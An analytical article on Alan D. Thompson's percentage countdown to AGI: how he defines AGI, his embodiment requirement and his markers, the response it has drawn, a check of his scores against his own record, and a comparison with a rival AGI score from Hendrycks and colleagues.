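# Reception and criticism of Alan D. Thompson's AGI countdown

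## What the countdown measures and how Thompson sets it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broadly human-level ability, rather than one that only plays chess or only translates. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition, so they also disagree about whether such a machine exists yet. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant, keeps a public running score, given as a percentage, of how close the world has come to AGI. He calls it a "conservative countdown" and dates its milestones back to 2020. The score reached 99% in September 2026 and was unchanged in November.

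Thompson also maintains the Models Table, a database of more than 800 large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). He writes *The Memo*, a roughly monthly paid newsletter that he says has more than 10,000 readers in 152 countries. The rest of his work is paid advising and speaking. He lists keynotes for Disney, AT&T and the governments of Victoria and the Northern Territory on *Speaking*, his page for event organisers.

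The countdown is a long table with the newest entry at the top. A typical entry has a month, a score, a summary of an AI event with a justification, and links to the announcement, paper or video. In July 2026, Thompson raised the score in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* from 97% to 98% after Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that can control a whole humanoid robot down to its fingers. His entry gives success rates for single tasks (92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in) and ends with a note on what robots still cannot do well enough.

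Many entries do not change the score. Thompson labels some of these "INFO" instead of giving a percentage, and uses them for robot videos, company forecasts and statements by prominent people that AGI has arrived. Others repeat the current score. In July 2025 he recorded that systems from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept the score at 94%. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he logged it as INFO, even though the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. He was waiting for progress in robots' dexterity, the senses, and the ability to keep learning after training.

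Thompson gives no formula for the entries and uses his own judgement to decide how many points each event earns. He gave four points to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in February 2024 and one to whole-body control of a humanoid robot in July 2026.

The percentage is Thompson's estimate of how much of the ability required for AGI has already been achieved by machines. A score of 99% does not mean that he puts the chance of AGI at 99%, and it does not indicate how long the last 1% will take. The score has risen unevenly, by 24 points between December 2023 and December 2024 and by 11 points in the following 21 months. Readers who wanted a date have had to fit their own curves to the entries. Four attempts from 2023, which Thompson posted under the table, gave dates ranging from January 2025 to October 2026.

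### Three definitions of AGI

A score of this kind needs a defined endpoint, which people who announce AGI often leave out. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Thompson does define AGI, but he gives three different definitions on the same page.

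At the top of the page, Thompson describes AGI as a machine that performs "at the level of an average (median) human". Further down, he asks for a machine that understands the world at least as well as any human "in practically every field" and can also interact with the world through a body. He then gives what he calls the short version, a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect".

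Suppose a robot can follow a recipe and cook a decent family dinner, but has no sense of taste. Its cooking passes if the standard is the average human, because most people's dinners are no better. If the standard is any human, the robot has to understand food as well as the best chefs do, unless cooking is one of the few fields exempted by the word "practically". If it must equal a human in every aspect, it fails however good the dinner is, because an ordinary home cook can taste food.

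AI could reach these thresholds years apart. The "any human" wording comes close to Thompson's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he sets at the level of an expert in practically any field. When he has had to choose, he has chosen the average human. In October 2025, replying to a rival AGI score that used a highly proficient, well-educated person as its standard, he objected that "AGI has always been about median capabilities" and that expert performance belongs to ASI. The median human is therefore the fairest standard for judging the countdown.

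Thompson describes this median human as a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager, or in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime and can hold about seven items in working memory. Her IQ is around 100 and her SAT score around 1050 out of 1600. She can make a cup of coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she cannot build a house. The portrait is a composite of different populations. The average SAT score, for example, describes people who take an American university admissions exam, which most people in the world never take.

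Thompson turns the portrait into a checklist of fifteen abilities, with columns for successive years of AI systems. Seven are cognitive, including being truthful and not inventing facts. Six are basic bodily abilities: sight, hearing, taste, touch, smell and the sense of where one's limbs are. The last two are making coffee and assembling furniture.

The score cannot be a plain count of the boxes, since each of the fifteen would be worth nearly seven points and Thompson often moves the score by one. The checklist also does not always match the entries: he has ticked furniture assembly in the column for 2026, but his November entries still treat it as open. Taste has a row but no tick. Because the row exists, the robot cook would lack something even by the median standard, so the checklist is stricter than the one-line definition above it.

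### Why the machine needs a body

Thompson's definition of AGI requires embodiment, the ability to sense and act on the physical world through a body such as a robot. Many definitions concern only the mind, and he acknowledges that this requirement makes his "slightly stricter" than some others.

One reader challenged Thompson on the requirement, citing Stephen Hawking, the physicist whose illness left him almost unable to move. The reader argued that paralysis did not reduce Hawking's intelligence, so putting a language model into a robot would make the model more useful but no smarter. Thompson replied that intelligence may include dealing with new or trying situations, and that some situations are physical. He added that Hawking had some two decades of full physical life before the disease began to weaken him, and that all the major IQ tests for under-18s involve handling objects such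 as blocks and cards. Thompson knows IQ testing from his earlier career, when he chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa, the high-IQ society.

These replies are weaker than Thompson needs. Hawking's healthy youth is evidence about how a mind becomes intelligent, and the blocks are evidence about how psychologists measure intelligence in children, but a mind that already reasons well might lose nothing by lacking hands. The point about physical situations is better, but it counts physical competence as part of intelligence, which is what the reader disputed. Requiring embodiment is best understood as a choice about what to measure. Someone who thinks of AGI as purely mental could accept every fact in Thompson's entries and conclude that machines reached AGI some time ago.

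The choice strongly affects which events count. Thompson raised the countdown from 88% at the end of 2024 to 98% in July 2026 in eight steps, six of them for robotics. The other two were for an AI-written scientific paper that passed peer review (91%) and for Nested Learning, a Google DeepMind design for models that keep learning while in use (96%). One of the robotics steps was for a partnership. Thompson (2026) recorded the move from 96% to 97% in the 16 January edition of *The Memo*, which led with the plan to put Google's Gemini models into Boston Dynamics' humanoid robots.

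The requirement also explains an oddity in how Thompson treats superintelligence (ASI), which he tracks separately. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists fifty indicators, from a first major new mathematical proof to faster-than-light travel, and its introductory letter places ASI after AGI. In his January 2026 newsletter, Thompson put the tally at 0 out of 50 and forecast no movement until after AGI. In *The Memo* of 24 May 2026, he raised it to 2 out of 50, with AGI still at 97%.

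By then Thompson had also identified Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, as likely to count as an early ASI model, though one without continual learning. He based this on its results on two written exams, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model without a body could therefore qualify as an early superintelligence while the countdown to average human ability still depended on robots improving their manual skills. That order makes little sense if the terms have their ordinary meanings, but it follows from Thompson's definitions, because he requires a body for AGI and not for ASI.

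### The markers and the score so far

For the stretch between 50% and 80%, Thompson published three markers, each of them approximate:

- **About 50%:** answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, a formula he takes from Anthropic, with the stress on truthfulness and grounding in fact.
- **About 60%:** a language model in a robot body that can move and handle objects autonomously.
- **About 80%:** the coffee test.

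The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can walk into a strange house, find and use the available tools, and make a cup of coffee from scratch. The test is difficult mostly because the house is unfamiliar. A robot arm can repeat a rehearsed sequence on a familiar coffee maker, but in a new kitchen it has to work out where the mugs are and how this particular coffee maker opens. Outsiders can check the percentage against the markers, including whether machines had really met each one when the score passed it.

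The list stops at 80%. In February 2025, with the score at 88%, Thompson wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as the combination of multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) and humanoid robots "comes to life". That is hard to check, since such robots already existed in some form. His entries for 2026 return to the more definite furniture test, in which a robot assembles a piece of IKEA furniture.

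Thompson describes the core motions of the furniture test as turning fasteners, inserting parts precisely, and reaching from floor to shelf with the whole body. His checklist puts it under the same heading as the coffee test, which requires the machine to act autonomously and without pre-programming, but specifies no product, time limit or success rate. His verdict on Gemini Robotics 2 gives some idea of the standard. He wrote that a robot that screwed in a light bulb on 36% of attempts was less reliable than a median human, and he left the test open, so one successful video would presumably not be enough.

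The table gives the score at nine points, with the development Thompson recorded at each.

| Date | Score | What Thompson recorded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | Google's Transformer, the design underlying modern language models |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that played games, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm |
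| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model |
| December 2023 | 64% | New mathematical results from a DeepMind system using a language model |
| December 2024 | 88% | o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length |
| April 2025 | 94% | NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, working autonomously in a home |
| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning |
| September to November 2026 | 99% | Furniture test still open |

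Thompson credited the first 10% to the founders of the field, including Alan Turing and John von Neumann. He must have assigned that figure in hindsight, since he dates the countdown's milestones from 2020.

By the autumn of 2026, Thompson considered the text-only part of the job finished. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday physical and social situations on which nine ordinary people had averaged 83.7%. Thompson wrote that the average person no longer reliably beat the leading models on any public text-only test. The countdown then stood at 98%, and he listed the remaining gaps as embodiment, adaptive learning (continuing to learn after training) and sensory grounding. He raised it to 99% later that month. In November, the furniture test was the main obstacle to reaching 100%. As of 25 November 2026, Thompson had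 last updated the page on 11 November.

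## What readers, researchers, journalists and online communities have said

The countdown has drawn little published criticism. As of November 2026, no forecaster or AI researcher appears to have written a sustained critique of it under their own name, and no research paper appears to analyse it. Thompson does not seem to have a Wikipedia article either. There is probably more opinion on Reddit and X, where passing remarks are hard to trace. The "AGI expert critique" section of Thompson's page is his own criticism of a rival AGI score, not expert criticism of the countdown.

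Most of the traceable response comes from Thompson's readers and from researchers who use his other work. Organisations that book or promote him as a speaker supply much of the praise.

### Readers

The most developed objection came from a reader, and Thompson printed it himself. The reader cited Stephen Hawking to argue against requiring AGI to have a body, and thought Thompson was too strict. In the reader's view, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were already "a kind of proto ASI", glitchy and strange, and needed only more agency and automation.

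The reader's argument depends on a thought experiment in which a cure lets Hawking move again without making him more intelligent. But Hawking had already learned whatever a body can teach, and a language model may not have.

Thompson came close to this point when he mentioned Hawking's healthy youth. He asked whether Hawking could have made his discoveries without ever falling over, moving pen and paper or playing with ball models. He left the question open, but one of his own entries gives some reason to doubt the answer he wanted. In his entry for the video generator Sora, he quoted OpenAI's description of a model that could "understand and simulate the physical world in motion". Sora has no body, so if OpenAI's description was accurate, a machine can learn at least some of what falling over teaches without one.

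Hawking's own case complicates his point about trying physical situations, since Hawking dealt with them through other people and machines acting for him. The assessment in an entry from September 2026 depends largely on whether such help counts. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, assembled three IKEA products, made deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs. They gave AI models the manual and asked them to find the mistakes or explain the next step. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. Thompson accepted that the leading models now had the visual and spatial reasoning for the job, but he kept the furniture test open because no robot had done the assembly. The reader who cited Hawking would presumably have accepted the reasoning as enough.

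The reply about children's IQ tests is the weakest. In a block puzzle, a child uses their hands mostly to show that they have worked out the pattern. A child who could describe the right arrangement without touching anything would show much the same understanding.

Several well-known people share this reader's impatience, and Thompson logs their statements under the words "AGI declared". Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term "AGI", announced in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks and the University of California, Berkeley, said in May that he thought it already existed. In August the computer scientist Paul Graham wrote that anyone from 1980 who saw current models would say the same. None of them mentions the countdown in the statements Thompson quotes, but their claims imply that a score of 97% or 98% was too low.

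In 2023, some readers treated the percentages as data and used them to project a date for AGI. Dennis Xiloj gave the table to GPT-4 twice, and a subscriber to *The Memo* fitted a polynomial curve, which gave the latest of the four dates. All four dates passed with the score below 100%, although the polynomial came close. The projections don't test whether the scores are right.

### Researchers who cite his work

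The top of the countdown page claims that Thompson's work "guides official AI policy" for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the UN and the G7. *Technical highlights* (Thompson, 2025), a two-page summary of his career, lists some of the documents that cite him and what each one cites. Four of these documents come from prominent institutions.

According to Thompson, the Microsoft and Apple documents both cite his analysis of frontier AI models. Microsoft's *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) tested whether language models could find and correct errors in 3,848 clinical texts, and found that doctors still did better. Apple's *UI-JEPA* (2024) presents a system that watches activity on a phone's screen and describes what the user is trying to do.

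The other two are about economics. *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, explains how economists could use language models in their work. Thompson lists it as citing his illustrated overview of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion et al., 2024) is an expert panel's report to the G7. Thompson lists it as citing his analysis of the data used to train GPT-5.

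By Thompson's own description, none of the four cites the countdown. Researchers who cite his account of a model or a dataset are not taking a position on how close the world is to AGI. He also lists a guide to training language models by the software company Weights & Biases, which cited one of his charts, and says that Allen AI and other laboratories used *What's in my AI?*, his 2022 study of training data. These citations and uses are decent evidence that specialists find his reference work useful. The countdown does not appear in *Technical highlights* or in the long biography on his website, *AI Consultant*.

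The claim about official policy goes further than these documents support. The Microsoft and Apple papers are technical research and set no policy. The G7 report comes closer, since finance ministers and central bank governors ordered the panel's creation. But GWU Competition Lab's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial and Economic Policy Making* (2025) describes the report as a reference for policymakers and notes that the panel's members differed in some of their views. A citation in the G7 report puts Thompson's dataset analysis in front of influential people, an achievement for someone working alone, but it does not make his work G7 policy. He also says he advises governments under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders cannot check that work.

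In *AI Consultant*, Thompson mistakenly writes that the US Government refers to his work. His footnote leads to the NBER paper, but the NBER, despite its name, is a private non-profit organisation. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, and thanked the Brookings Institution and Longview Philanthropy for financial support. He also sat on the panel that wrote the G7 report, so two of the four prominent citations involve the same economist.

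### Press, podcasts and forums

Little news coverage mentions the score. The nearest example is a market-news item, AllMind AI's *We Are on the Brink of Superintelligence, Says Dr. Alan D. Thompson*, which summarises his views for investors. It puts AGI at 94% complete, Thompson's figure between April and September 2025, but doesn't explain how he arrives at it or mention that much of the missing 6% was about robots. AllMind AI also attributes the number to his superintelligence checklist, which is a separate list. The item appears beside the stock symbols of Microsoft, Google, Apple and Spotify, and concludes that superhuman AI is becoming an imminent concern for markets.

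Thompson has appeared in or advised on a good deal of television and radio, but the programmes named in his biography are mostly about gifted children. They include *Child Genius* for Warner Bros. and *Making Child Prodigies* for the Australian broadcaster ABC.

The biography also mentions that someone called him a "hyper-optimist" on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular American podcast. *AI Consultant* links to a video but gives neither the speaker's name nor the episode. The remark could have been praise, a warning or a joke, and may not have been about the countdown. Thompson evidently does not mind it, since he repeats it. The label is slightly at odds with his description of the countdown as conservative, although a person can be cautious about when AGI will arrive and very hopeful about what it will do.

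There is even less discussion on forums. Around May 2026, a user of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, posted a link to *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), which lists fifty indicators of superintelligence. A copy of the post shows no comments and one point, the number every submission starts with. The copy may date from soon after the link was posted, and the link was to the checklist, not the countdown.

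Thompson has complained about indifference more than about critics. In *Dear Diary*, Thompson (2025) addressed a reader in a future utopia, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and described his own time as "a very uncomfortable limbo" in which AGI was in sight but government, medicine and the economy carried on as before. He blamed inertia and wrote that "the technology is not the blocker". A sceptic could argue from the same facts that the technology is the blocker, since machines so close to human ability should have changed more by then, but Thompson does not address this possibility.

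### Promoters, standing and commercial interest

The warmest descriptions of Thompson come from people organizing events. *Technical highlights* opens with praise from IBM and NASA but doesn't name the people who gave it. The IBM quotation recommends him as a keynote speaker, and the NASA one calls him a "one-man powerhouse of AI knowledge and analyses". A Northern Territory government events page, OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, introduces him as a world expert who advises most of the Fortune 500. Its paragraph on his education matches his own biography almost word for word. In his summary, Thompson claims only that his newsletter, *The Memo*, has readers at most of those companies. He calls the newsletter an advisory and its readers clients, which may be how having readers at these companies became advising them.

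ICMI's *Exploring the Impact of AI with Dr. Alan D Thompson* (2025) is a friendly interview on a site that promotes him to businesses as a speaker. In it, Thompson defined AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an expert human in practically any field. His own site uses that definition for ASI, and eight months later he criticised the rival score for setting AGI at expert level. The interview answer may have been a slip. But the countdown stood at 88% when ICMI published the interview, and a business audience could easily have taken that figure as progress toward a machine with expert ability in nearly everything. The discrepancy could support an argument that his criteria are vague, though no named critic seems to have used it that way.

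No one seems to have challenged him in print over his research standing or his commercial interest, so there are no replies from him to report. According to *AI Consultant*, he took a bachelor's degree covering computer science, AI and psychology at Edith Cowan University in 2004, later studied gifted education at Flinders University, and received a doctorate from Emerson in 2021. He turned his dissertation into a book, *Connected: Intuition and Resonance in Smart People*. He describes himself as an independent researcher with no institutional affiliation. He independently published the papers on AI models listed in *Technical highlights*, and the only journal it names is that of Australian Mensa, which ran his essay "The new irrelevance of intelligence" in 2020. He calls the essay polarising, and left Mensa after it appeared.

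Thompson's credentials matter little for the Models Table, because anyone can compare an entry with the developer's announcement. The countdown depends more on his own judgement, and his biography lists no published research in robotics, the field that has moved the score most since 2024. However, a robotics professor would know more about robot hands but would still have to guess what share of AGI a better one represents, because no qualification exists for deciding that.

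Thompson charges US$70 a month for *The Memo* and offers a keynote on AGI and superintelligence. The countdown page invites visitors to subscribe at both the top and the bottom. A score near 100% helps advertise his advice about what comes next, which gives him a reason to favour high numbers. He might also have a reason to delay reaching 100%, since a finished countdown would produce no more news. Neither incentive shows that he has distorted an entry. He left the score unchanged when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, though few of his subscribers would have objected to another point.

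## Testing the countdown against its own record

Thompson's several years of dated entries let anyone check whether his scores ran ahead of what machines could do and whether he applied them consistently. His having a reason to exaggerate does not show that he did. The calculations below are new and do not summarise anyone's published objection.

The record is only useful if Thompson has left the old numbers alone, and he seems to have done so. A copy of his page from 26 March 2025, when the score was 92%, has the same percentage for every entry that also appears in the November 2026 version. The scores in his newsletter, *The Memo*, also match the record, at 72% on 1 May 2024, 74% on 11 June and 75% on 5 July. He has edited some of the text around the numbers. For example, he removed a note dismissing a 2023 rumour about OpenAI, and a December 2024 entry about an electronic nose appeared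 later. He marked his May 2024 entry for OpenAI's GPT-4o "Amended", but does not give the earlier wording or score there.

### The projected dates

The four dates that readers projected in 2023 were not forecasts by Thompson, though he published them.

| Made in | Method | Projected date of 100% | Score at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4, given the table by Dennis Xiloj | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
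| July 2023 | Polynomial curve fitted by a newsletter reader | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | Chart by a reader called "SecretMan" | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4, given the table again by Xiloj | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

The December projection was based on the most data and had the largest error. Thompson had just raised the score by eight points in a single month, and GPT-4's new date required it to keep rising by about 2.8 points a month. The polynomial, which Thompson called "more conservative", required only a little over one point a month. It came closest, falling one point short, although its error in time was still growing in November 2026.

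In *The Memo* of 31 October 2023, Thompson discussed a prediction by Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. He told readers that the countdown contained "my predictions for AGI being achieved much sooner than that". The countdown's table gives no date for Thompson's prediction, and "much sooner" is too vague to be proved wrong on any particular date. But by November 2026, about three-quarters of the time between that newsletter and the start of 2028 had passed.

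Others have stated his forecast more definitely than he has. In November 2025, with the score at 96%, the *Financial Sense Newshour* podcast titled an interview with him "AGI by 2026". The wording is the programme's and may not be his.

### Why the score slowed down

During 2023, the score rose from 39% to 64%, or about 2.1 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 100% around May 2025, when it was actually 94%. Over the longer period from March 2023 to December 2024, it rose by 40 points, or about 1.9 a month. In the next 23 months, to November 2026, it rose by 11 points, or about 0.5 a month.

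The countdown's slowdown does not show that AI progress slowed to a quarter of its earlier speed. At the start of the slow period, OpenAI's o3 could solve about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the hardest tier. Thompson insisted that progress was exponential. In July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, he criticised the mathematician Terence Tao for predicting a month earlier that they would not, but he did not change his own score in response to the result.

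A score capped at 100 can slow down regardless of what happens in AI, especially when one person decides the size of each increase. In December 2024, after Thompson gave four points to o3, 12 remained, so three more increases of that size would have finished the countdown. Robots still could not assemble furniture, so he had to declare AGI without that ability or give smaller increases. He chose smaller increases, and no event since then has earned more than two points. Since September 2025, every increase has been a single point. Thompson uses whole numbers, so at 99%, a breakthrough that would have earned five points in 2023 now earns nothing unless it completes the countdown.

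The numbers may also reflect a real slowdown. Most of the abilities still missing after 2024 were physical, and robots may be improving more slowly than language models. The score cannot separate these explanations, because Thompson decides both how much an event is worth and how much remains.

### Markers passed before machines met them

Thompson's markers at about 50% (truthfulness), 60% (a language model in a robot body) and 80% (the coffee test) allow a more direct test. The countdown reached 50% in June 2023 and 81% in September 2024, but his checklist of the median human's abilities has no tick for truthfulness or coffee-making before the 2026 column.

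The entry that brought the countdown to 50% was for a technique called inference-time intervention. Researchers at Harvard found the parts of a language model whose activity best separated true statements from false ones, and shifted that activity while the model was writing. This was a method for making models more truthful, not evidence that they had become truthful. The following month, Thompson recorded that Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 0.69 out of 1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, against 0.60 for GPT-4. In February 2025, with the countdown at 90%, he noted that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% on a test designed to make models invent facts about people. He did not record truthfulness as cleared until October 2026, when the countdown was at 99%, which cannot reasonably be called "around 50%".

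The countdown did better on its 60% marker, which was arguably met in time. In March 2023, Thompson wrote that the countdown "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". That December, he raised the score from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra, a Google model without a body, mainly because it scored over 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, Thompson could reasonably say that robots had already met the condition. In July he had logged RT-2, a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, which succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations on average.

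The 80% marker is the most confusing. In September 2024, Thompson logged videos of 1X's robot NEO and wrote that it had walked into a strange house and made filter coffee from scratch, with a question mark after the part about finding and using the tools. He identified this as Wozniak's test, which was supposed to mark 80%, but labelled the entry INFO and left the score at 76%. Later that month he raised the score to 81% for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that could not handle physical objects.

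Thompson also seems to have been unsure whether NEO had passed the coffee test. In December 2024 he listed making coffee among the jobs that humanoids might soon learn in simulated worlds, and in September 2026 he credited the coffee test again. Either NEO passed in 2024 and the checklist is wrong, or it did not and the score went past 80% two years early.

The tick for furniture assembly in the 2026 column is probably a forecast. The columns for 2022 to 2024 are named after AI systems (GPT-4, Gemini and "LLM + Robot"), but the last two are headed only "2025" and "2026". This suggests that Thompson filled them in ahead of time, though he does not label them as forecasts. If so, the furniture prediction would have until the end of December 2026 to come true, and it would not contradict the November entries in which he calls the test open. The ticks for truthfulness and coffee might also be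 forecasts, so they are weak evidence on their own. His dated entries from September and October 2026 are better evidence, and they point to the same year.

### What a point is worth

The increases in Thompson's countdown follow no formula and vary widely in size. He added eight points for DeepMind's block-stacking model Gato, six for GPT-4, five each for Gemini Ultra and o1, four each for Sora and o3, and none for Olympiad gold.

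Some of the differences are defensible. Helix, a system from the robotics company Figure, earned two points in February 2025 for letting humanoid robots work together and pick up unfamiliar household objects. That is far more impressive than stacking blocks, but Thompson noted in the entry that Gato was "doing some of this nearly 3 years ago". The first machine to combine such different skills may deserve more credit than a better one later.

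Other pairs are harder to explain. Thompson added a point for the partnership between Google and Boston Dynamics in January 2026, but in August he added nothing for GEN-1.5, a robot model from Generalist AI that could learn a new manual task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, including opening jars and working zips. Thompson therefore gave more credit to a plan than to a working system that had made progress on two of the remaining gaps, adaptive learning and physical skill.

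The larger inconsistency is in whether the countdown measures AI against average people or experts. In his entry for Gemini Ultra, Thompson gave average people's MMLU score as 34.5%, which he labelled AGI, and experts' as 89.8%, which he labelled ASI. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, and Gemini Ultra improved on that by less than four percentage points. That gain should hardly have affected a countdown to median ability, although Thompson also gave Gemini Ultra credit for handling images, sound and video.

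The same problem appears in mathematics. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad and Thompson added a point. A year later, he added none for a gold-medal result. The median human would win neither medal, so only the second decision fits his definition. By July 2025 he had become stricter, writing in his entry for xAI's Grok 4 that the score would not change until there were "further average human-like capabilities", but he did not apply this to earlier entries. Gemini Ultra, o1, o3, the Olympiad silver and the new mathematical results of December 2023 together account for 18 points. Some of those points were probably for more ordinary abilities, but a consistent median standard would still have produced a lower score at the end of 2024.

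Thompson's best defence is that he dates and explains each step, usually with links to the evidence. Nobody could make these comparisons otherwise. He also added no points for Grok 4, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 or, later, GPT-6 Astra, though someone who only wanted a bigger number would have.

In November 2026, Thompson publicly withdrew an entry from his separate list of superintelligence indicators. The entry credited 48 AI agents with finding an unrecorded Maya site in Mexico, but archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper that the agents missed. He left the text up with a warning and an explanation, but the countdown itself has no entry that lowers the score.

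This openness is a good answer to anyone who suspects Thompson of hiding his reasoning, but critics can still call his scoring vague. A reader can see why he thought o1 was important, but not why it was worth five points instead of two. If the percentages were removed from the entries, a careful reader could probably guess which events he considered important, but could not reconstruct the score.

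### "Artificial general intelligence is here"

On 25 October 2023, Thompson issued a media release titled *Artificial general intelligence is here*. He defined AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human and wrote that the models of 2023 were "exceeding this already". He cited GPT-4's results on tests of intelligence, creativity and theory of mind (working out what other people think), and said the most powerful models had abilities beyond those of the brightest humans. In the same release, he put the countdown at 55%.

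Thompson did not explain how AGI could have arrived and also be 55% complete. The release does not mention the obvious explanation, that machines already had the mind and needed only a body, and his later scoring does not fit it. If only the body was missing, he should have given most of the remaining 45 points for progress in robots. Between the release and December 2024, he raised the score by 33 points, from 55% to 88%. Three of those points were for robots, and one was for Genie 2, which generates simulated worlds for training agents. The other 29 were for AI systems without bodies. Either those systems were still far from AGI in October 2023, or Thompson gave 29 points for reaching a level that machines had already passed.

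A better explanation is that the models were uneven. In his newsletter six days later, Thompson described AGI as average human performance "in any field" and wrote of it as still to come. By that standard, a model could beat most people on a dozen tests, fail at many ordinary tasks, and reasonably count as about half finished. This may be what he meant, but the definition in the release does not include "in any field".

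He also explained in the newsletter that "a run-in with a misinformed 'leader'" in Australia had prompted the release, and most of its text is a warning to leaders he thought were ignoring AI. The release works better as advocacy than as measurement, and it is the clearest example of hype in his record because its title made a claim that his own score contradicted.

Thompson made one checkable claim in the release, that the advance was speeding up and was "exponential rather than linear". For a while the score's rise fit this claim, going from about 1.6 points a month in the first ten months of 2023 to about 2.4 a month from then until December 2024. Then it slowed sharply. The score could not have kept accelerating for long anyway, since it cannot double once it has passed 50%.

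### Whether the countdown is conservative

The word "conservative" suits some parts of the countdown better than others. Thompson's definition of AGI is stricter than many because it requires a body. He has also resisted early declarations of AGI. His entry for GPT-3 quotes Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, calling the model AGI, but gives a score of 30%. When Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI, Thompson put the score at 48%.

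But a conservative estimate should err on the low side, so later evidence tends to raise it. In 2023 and 2024, Thompson mostly erred on the high side. He moved the countdown past his markers for truthfulness and probably coffee before machines had met them, and he raised it in large steps for expert abilities that the median human does not have. In October 2023, he also used the countdown to argue that a DeepMind scientist's forecast was too slow.

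Thompson has been much more cautious since 2025. When NEO was working autonomously in a home that April, he could have argued that multimodal models and humanoid robots had been combined, which was his condition for 100%. Instead, he added two points, bringing the countdown to 94%. The later entries deserve the label "conservative", but the 99% total still includes the generous points he added in 2023 and 2024.

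## How the countdown compares with a rival score, crowd forecasts and expert surveys

In October 2025, 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published their own percentage score for progress toward AGI, with 100% meaning AGI. They put GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. Thompson had put GPT-4 at 48%, and o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5, at 88%.

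In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper was not a reply to Thompson. They wanted a definition concrete enough to test because people kept changing the criteria for AGI as machines met them.

### How the rival score works

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They grouped tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10 points, and adapted human tests for use on AI systems.

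| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost only one point in the three areas closest to schoolwork. Most of the 43 points it lost were for things people can do without much education, such as remembering what happened last week.

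Thompson's checklist of the median human covers some of the same abilities but is more generous. He ticked sight and a seven-item working memory for GPT-4. On the rival scale, GPT-4 got no points for vision and two for working memory, a category that includes remembering voices, images and long videos. The weights differ too. Thompson added one point for Nested Learning, but a model that could reliably store new memories would gain ten points on the rival scale.

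The two scores show similar improvement in AI, roughly doubling between GPT-4 and the later model, but they differ on how much was left to do. A small part of the gap may come from the choice of model, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and Thompson compared o3 with GPT-5's "thinking" mode. He also quotes GPT-5's score as 58%, one point above the total in the paper.

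### Thompson's four objections

Thompson responded on 16 October 2025, with the countdown at 95%. He agreed that current models were "jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others, but argued that the authors had set the standard at expert level just as machines were about to reach AGI.

He is right that the standard is above the median. Most adults could not answer the sample questions about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and Iran's Guardian Council. But a well-educated adult still falls well short of Thompson's standard for ASI.

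A lower standard would also have raised GPT-5's score only slightly. Full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would have raised it from 57% to 58%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 39%, still nine points below Thompson's figure. A median standard might have added points for reasoning or speed, but probably none for storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero and the average person does well.

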